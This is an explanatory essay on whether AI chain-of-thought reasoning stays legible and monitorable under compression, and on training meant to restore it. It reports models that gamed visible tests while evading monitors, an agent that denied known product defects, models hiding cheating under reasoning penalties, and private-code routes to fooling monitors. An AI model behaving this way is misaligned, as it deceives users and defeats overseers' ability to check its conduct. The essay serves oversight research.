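Few studies have asked people to read raw reasoning. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* had 100 people each read five examples of one kind of reasoning and rate them from 1 to 5. On whether they could follow each step without confusion, DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored 3.46, summaries of it 4.54, and correct solutions generated by an algorithm 4.84. R1's reasoning scored 4.65 for mental demand, twice as much as the algorithm's solutions.

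These ratings show how clear the text seemed, which may differ from how well people understood it. Someone who feels confident after reading a summary may have missed something that was clear in R1's original text. *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to visualise reasoning, asked participants to summarise the model's strategy, find the step where it became confident, and estimate how much of the text consisted of checking. Answers to these questions can be wrong, so the tasks are closer to a test of comprehension, if the researchers have a reliable answer key.

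Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a model's reasoning a later one depends on. To establish the correct answers, they took reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Then 80 people, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a later sentence and four earlier ones marked in the text, and chose which of the four it depended on.

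People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking more time didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or familiarity with AI reasoning. The most popular choice was right on only 40% of the questions. People scored 38% on R1's reasoning but only 21% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, which suggests that people were consistently drawn to sentences that looked relevant but had no effect.

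Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language very differently from people, but their own example suggests a more modest conclusion. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restates the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres. The test instead counts "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" as correct, because the model wrote something else at that point when this remark was removed. The 60 metres still comes from the problem, so a person who chose the sentence with the facts would have explained the content correctly but failed to predict the order in which the model wrote things.

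The method makes such cases more likely. Levy and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable token, so a tiny change in probabilities could produce a completely different next sentence. The problems were also easy enough for both models to solve every time, so the models may not have needed much of the text. The study is good evidence that people can't predict how deleting a sentence will affect a model's output, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand reasoning the model needs. The text was wordy and mostly fluent, so the results don't show how much worse people would do with shorthand.

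### A test with an answer key

A better test would ask readers what a line does, then change that line and see whether the model behaves as they said. In the changed animal puzzle from the previous section, for example, the model puts Dog first, tries Fish in slot 4 and writes "F4 x". Readers would say whether the line means that Fish can never go in slot 4, or only that it can't go there if Dog is first.

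The researchers would then replace "F4 x" with each reading in plain words and have the model continue many times. Suppose the model tries Dog in another position in 60% of continuations from the original line, 58% after "Fish can't be last if Dog is first", and 5% after "Fish can never be last". In that case, the model was treating the line as conditional, and readers who said so were right. If the figure for the original line were 6%, the model would have been treating a failed attempt as a general rule. A monitor needs to find mistakes like this, and a reader who only knew the correct solution would miss it.

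Running many continuations avoids Levy and colleagues' problem, because one unusual sentence would hardly change the percentages. Replacing the line also works for steps that the model would have written anyway, which Du and colleagues' measure scores as unimportant. The replacement could affect the model just because its style differs, so the researchers should also reword some lines whose meaning is certain and check that the model's behaviour stays the same.

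Some readers should see only the question and the line's position, to show how much people can guess. Subtracting their score from the score of readers who see the original chain of thought gives the legibility defined in the previous section. A third group should see the whole chain of thought rewritten in full sentences. If this group does much better than readers of the original, the notation is keeping readers from understanding something they otherwise could. If readers of both versions do badly, the difficulty is in the reasoning or in what the text leaves out.

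The main drawback is the time readers need. Long chains of thought have hundreds of steps, and Levy and colleagues' participants needed about an hour for 50 questions. Researchers could concentrate on steps that change the outcome, as long as they also included some that the model nearly always writes and lines that no reader can understand. If no plain replacement makes the model behave as it did after the original line, the line may be working as a cue, like the strange words in QwQ's reasoning, and may have no English equivalent.

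## What compression does to monitoring, and whether training can undo it

Compressed reasoning can defeat a monitor by leaving out information the monitor needs or by expressing it in a form the monitor can't follow. According to *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, monitoring works only if the reasoning contains enough information about the property being monitored and the monitor can extract it. A better monitor can help with hard notation but not with missing content, so it matters which problem compression causes.

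### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

The broadest evidence comes from a study by Melody Guan and colleagues, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. They built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In an *intervention* evaluation, the researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and a monitor must tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer. A *process* evaluation uses problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In an *outcome-property* evaluation, the monitor predicts something measurable about the output, such as whether it rigs the tests.

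The basic score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches times the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A small model reasoning at length could nearly match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

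These comparisons mostly varied how much effort a model put in, so the shorter texts probably contained less reasoning, not the same reasoning in fewer words. They are good evidence that monitors work less well when models reason less, but weak evidence about the effects of shorthand.

Results from follow-up questions also suggest that content was missing from the original reasoning. When OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy", monitors did better, especially if the original reasoning was short. The reasoning that models wrote before replying helped more than the replies did. Some of this later reasoning may have clarified points already in the original text, and the study doesn't separate such clarification from new information.

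*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that letting models write more during reinforcement learning may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improves performance.

OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. Average monitorability rose early and then changed little. But it fell on some tasks, including GPQA questions with a hint that gave away the answer, where the reasoning also got shorter during training. The likely cause is that the models left reasoning out, because they could take the answer from the hint and had little need to write anything. Cryptic notation would be more likely on hard problems that need long reasoning.

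However, results from hint tasks are noisy. If a model changes its answer by chance, a monitor that correctly finds no influence from the hint appears to have missed it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* to make the results less sensitive to noise.

OpenAI's later models also make the 2025 average less reassuring. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra lists efforts to save computation as one cause of less transparent reasoning.

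### Shorter reasoning that admits more

In early 2026, two researchers tested the side effects of a length penalty by training Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems, with smaller rewards for longer correct answers. They then asked the models 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, another model judged whether the reasoning presented the hint as a reason for that answer. Surprisingly, the more a model's reasoning had shortened during training, as measured on a separate set of mathematics problems, the more often it presented the hint as a reason.

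An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, found that length penalties made models less faithful, but it measured faithfulness by searching the reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor". That method counts "The professor says A, but I must decide for myself" as disclosure even if the model then chooses A because of the professor, whereas the newer experiment does not.

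The two researchers applied both methods to the earlier paper's models. The keyword search reproduced that paper's results for all but one model. With their own measure, admissions of relying on the hints rose as the penalty got stronger. The two findings are compatible, because a compressed model can mention hints less often but be more open about relying on them. Moving the hint to another part of the prompt also changed the rates considerably, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

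The penalty may increase admissions partly because it produces more short answers, which may be more candid. To estimate this effect, the researchers applied the original Qwen3-4B's admission rate at each length to the lengths the compressed models wrote. This accounted for only about 41% of the increase under the strongest penalty, and they couldn't explain the rest.

A model can admit to using a hint in one sentence, so a chain of thought can keep the admission and lose most of the argument. In a programming task from the same experiment, the models had to move one function out of a class and return all the code. The most compressed model often left out the functions after that one, and a judge couldn't tell from its reasoning that it would. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function needed editing, the model's performance recovered, which showed that it had skipped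 only the copying. Neither test involved notation that the judge couldn't read.

Compression can also change how much misconduct there is to catch. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared six compression methods on tests of safety, hallucination and multilingual ability. One method lowered Qwen3-8B's score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones from 68.8% to 58.8%, while another, which removes individual tokens from the reasoning, lowered it only to 65.3%. They didn't test monitors, but a monitor that catches the same share of misconduct will miss more cases if the model misbehaves more often.

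### What compressed reasoning lost

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt to damage reasoning by compression and then repair it, in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA questions for 200 steps with the Xiaomi researchers' length penalty, which had led Qwen3 to write lines like "cosine even, sine odd". GPT-5.6-Luna then graded the reasoning for legibility (L) and coverage (C) on Emmons and colleagues' 0–4 scales. Each chain of thought's monitorability score is √(L × C).

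| Model | GPQA tokens | GPQA score | GPQA accuracy | AIME tokens | AIME score | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.79 | 50.4% | 2,646 | 3.87 | 77.9% |
| 100 compression steps | 367 | 3.62 | 46.5% | 1,583 | 3.73 | 60.8% |
| 200 compression steps | 261 | 3.48 | 44.3% | 1,255 | 3.63 | 58.8% |
| 200 steps, then repair | 384 | 3.66 | 46.6% | 1,637 | 3.69 | 64.2% |

On GPQA, average coverage fell from 3.67 to 3.24 over the 200 steps. The paper gives no separate average for legibility, but its other figures limit how far legibility could have fallen. The average of √(legibility × coverage) can't exceed √(average legibility × average coverage), so the compressed model's average legibility was at least 3.480² / 3.235, or 3.74. The original model can't have scored above 4, so legibility fell by at most 0.26, while coverage fell by 0.44. On AIME, the same calculation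 shows that legibility fell by at most 0.14, while coverage fell by 0.37.

Most of the measured loss was in coverage, which suggests that the model left reasoning out. But shorthand can also lower coverage scores, so it may account for some of the loss.

Anwar and colleagues also didn't have a monitor look for misconduct in the compressed reasoning. A fall of 0.3 in a judge's score doesn't show how many more cases a monitor would miss.

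### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

The repair is a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For a problem x, a chain of thought z and an output o that is |o| tokens long, the reward is

r = (1/|o|) × [ log π(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σ π(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the model's probability of writing the output, and z₁ to zₙ are the chains of thought from n attempts at the same problem, including z itself. Suppose there are four attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98, divided by the output's length. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0, because the reasoning would not help predict the output.

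The reward doesn't use correct answers, labelled misconduct or a monitor's verdict. It treats all attempts above the 75th percentile in a group as equally good, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. Anwar and colleagues had already used this measure of information to protect reasoning during ordinary reinforcement learning. Here they use it as the only reward, after the reasoning has already been damaged.

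A model could earn the reward with a private code, for instance by writing "teapot" before one answer and "gravel" before another. To discourage this, a second term limits how far the outputs that follow a given text can move from what they were before the repair:

χ² = Σₒ (π_new(o | x, z) − π_old(o | x, z))² / π_old(o | x, z)

The researchers set a limit on the average of this quantity, usually between 0.4 and 1. If only two outputs are possible and they were equally likely before, turning a meaningless word into a perfect signal for one of them adds exactly 1. Real outputs are longer, and small changes in their wording also count toward the limit. The limit therefore makes a new code harder to develop but doesn't rule it out.

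With a budget of 1, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score on GPQA and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME it recovered 24% and kept 73%. AIME is probably the better test, because the GPQA evaluation questions were part of the larger set used for training. The repair didn't reduce accuracy, but it restored little of the accuracy lost to compression, which was 19 points on AIME.

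Stopping the compression halfway would have worked about as well. On GPQA, the model with 100 compression steps nearly matches the repaired one in reasoning length and accuracy, and its score is only 0.04 lower. On AIME, its score is slightly higher than the repaired model's, but its accuracy is lower. The repair did more for the worst reasoning on GPQA, where the lowest-scoring of four attempts at each question averaged 3.44 for the repaired model and 3.34 for the 100-step model.

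The grading is also less stable than scores with two decimal places suggest. In another comparison in the paper, what appears to be the same repaired model scores 3.47 on GPQA instead of 3.66. That difference is slightly larger than the entire gain from the repair, so scores are safe to compare only within one round of grading.

### Results with real monitors

Anwar and colleagues used monitors with two models that had learned to hide misconduct. They had rewarded one, a Qwen2.5-7B model, for passing visible programming tests and evading a monitor. The other, a version of GPT-OSS-120B playing a customer-support agent, had learned from synthetic documents to deny known product defects. Some of those documents described a monitor and a threat of shutdown.

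| Misconduct | How often, before → after repair | Caught, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing only the visible tests | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% | 3% → 4% |
| Denying a known defect | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% | 9% → 1% |

Both models misbehaved less, and monitors caught more of the remaining misconduct, though the programming monitor still missed most of it. Without the limit on changed meanings, that monitor caught 55% but raised false alarms on 20% of the other programs, and the model solved fewer than half as many problems.

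The researchers also checked whether the repair had given the Qwen model's reasoning new meanings. They gave the repaired model's chains of thought to the unrepaired model and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 48.2% for the repaired model and 12% when it used its own reasoning. The repaired model's reasoning therefore worked about as well for a model that couldn't have learned any new meanings. In a model that hadn't been deliberately damaged, the repair training raised two monitors' accuracy at predicting unsafe answers by 3 to 11 points across three tests.

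None of these models had gone through compression, so the results are better evidence about missing or evasive content than about shorthand.

### Readable sentences or only informative ones

The model that wrote the reasoning also measures how informative it is, so the repair doesn't reward readability. Shuffling the labels of all the reasoning tokens would make the text unreadable but leave the reward unchanged. The limit on changed meanings doesn't ensure readability either, because it preserves whatever meanings the text already had, including those of an established private notation.

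The repaired GPT-OSS-120B seems to have stayed readable. Its average legibility on GPQA is at least 3.88, by the same calculation used for the compressed model. But the original model wrote readable English, and compression had barely changed that. A model with notation like Mythos 5's in the card puzzle would be a much harder test, because the same training might lead it to add more card symbols instead of explaining them.

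A model can also make its output predictable just by stating it in its reasoning. All ten printed examples of the repaired customer-support agent's reasoning end with a line such as "Final answer: yes". When the answer is a single word, that line makes it almost fully predictable. The examples also cite the internal records that confirm each defect, which the monitor needs, and coverage rose on GPQA, so the repair restored some of the reasoning too. But the reward alone does not distinguish a good explanation from an early answer.

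### Simpler remedies

Rewards for ordinary language address the notation. A program could lower the reward for each missing verb, stray foreign word or undefined abbreviation. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language worked this way and slightly reduced performance, though Chinese words still appear in V3.2's English reasoning. Such a reward might lead the model to write "BC blk" as a sentence, but it wouldn't make the model include its reason for testing only three orders.

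The language reward would also have to outweigh the length penalty. With a penalty of 0.0002 per token, as in the earlier example, writing 200 extra tokens to make full sentences lowers the reward by 0.04. Unless the language reward adds more than that, the model still earns more reward by writing fragments.

Training on clean traces can help with both problems, since good examples contain full sentences and all the steps. DeepSeek did this before R1's reinforcement learning. But o3's loops became more common after training that included supervised learning on its reasoning, so this approach isn't guaranteed to work. A model may also copy the layout of someone else's solution while reaching the answer in its own way.

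Having a second model rewrite the reasoning is the safest of the three for the model being monitored. It doesn't change that model's training or the text it works from, so it doesn't reduce accuracy or create an incentive to hide anything. But the rewriter can only guess at what the text leaves out, so a monitor should see the original alongside the rewrite, with the guesses marked.

When the content is missing, developers can compress less, ask follow-up questions, or use a smaller model that reasons for longer. They can also reward the model when a monitor judges it correctly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives a model 4 points when the monitor correctly detects a behaviour, subtracts 2 for a missed detection or a false alarm, and gives 0 when the monitor correctly finds nothing. This strongly rewards openness, but a model that deliberately answers wrongly and says so in its reasoning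 earns 4 points, while one that just answers correctly earns none. The paper acknowledges that its method isn't guaranteed to preserve general accuracy. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier attempts to reward monitor accuracy had limited and inconsistent results.

### Whether training for readable text hides the reasoning

An objection to all these rewards is that a model may learn to write reasoning that the grader scores highly while something else drives its answer. OpenAI's "Depurate differently" model learned to hide its cheating when training penalised reasoning that revealed it. The Qwen2.5 model is a more extreme case, as its monitor caught only 9 of 663 hacks before the repair.

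The customer-support agent shows how readable such text can be. In one example, it writes in full sentences that it must check the public registry of advisories, finds no entry there and answers "no", although internal records confirm the defect. A grader would have little reason to mark this down for legibility. The model had only read about a monitor, and nobody had rewarded or penalised its reasoning.

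However, these cases involve pressure on what the reasoning reveals, and a reward for complete sentences needn't create any. Other researchers have split the training reward into one part for the output and one for the reasoning, and predict trouble when the two conflict. If training rewards rigged tests and penalises any mention of rigging, the model earns the most reward by rigging them without saying so. A penalty only for missing verbs wouldn't create this conflict, because the model could write "I will rig the tests" without losing any reward.

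OpenAI has some evidence that light pressure does little harm. It accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training and found no clear loss of monitorability. But it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure would reduce monitorability. It therefore still tries to avoid grading reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it stays monitorable either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can make reasoning harder to monitor. A length penalty also shapes the text, even though it doesn't depend on what the text says. A developer that compresses reasoning has already put pressure on it, so refusing to reward readability doesn't keep it natural.

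A crude language reward is probably the safest. A program that counts verbs can't distinguish a confession from a denial, so it can't favour either. A model asked to grade clarity might mark down hesitation, wrong turns or an awkward admission, which would create the conflict that a simple count avoids. But a model can satisfy a verb counter with padding, so developers would have to watch for that too.

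The risk is also growing because models have become better at controlling their reasoning. OpenAI once described models' weak control as good news for monitoring. But according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed 60.9% of instructions to change its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compression may add to this control. GPT-OSS-120B followed 3.2% of such instructions at first and 9.1% after 200 steps, or 6.1% after adjusting for its shorter reasoning, and the repair didn't reverse the increase.

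A model that can control the text of its chain of thought won't necessarily use that control to deceive. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability in 12 models, using six of OpenAI's evaluations, and found that the relationship between the two depended on the task. Inc. Russia also reports tests in which models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Developers could test the objection by training two copies of a compressed model, one with a language reward, and giving both the same hint questions. If the rewarded copy's text is more legible and monitors detect the hint's influence at least as often as in the other copy, the reward has made the reasoning easier to read without hiding its cause. If legibility rises but detection falls, the objection is right. The developers would have to keep the hint questions and the monitor out of training,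 or the model could learn to satisfy them as well.
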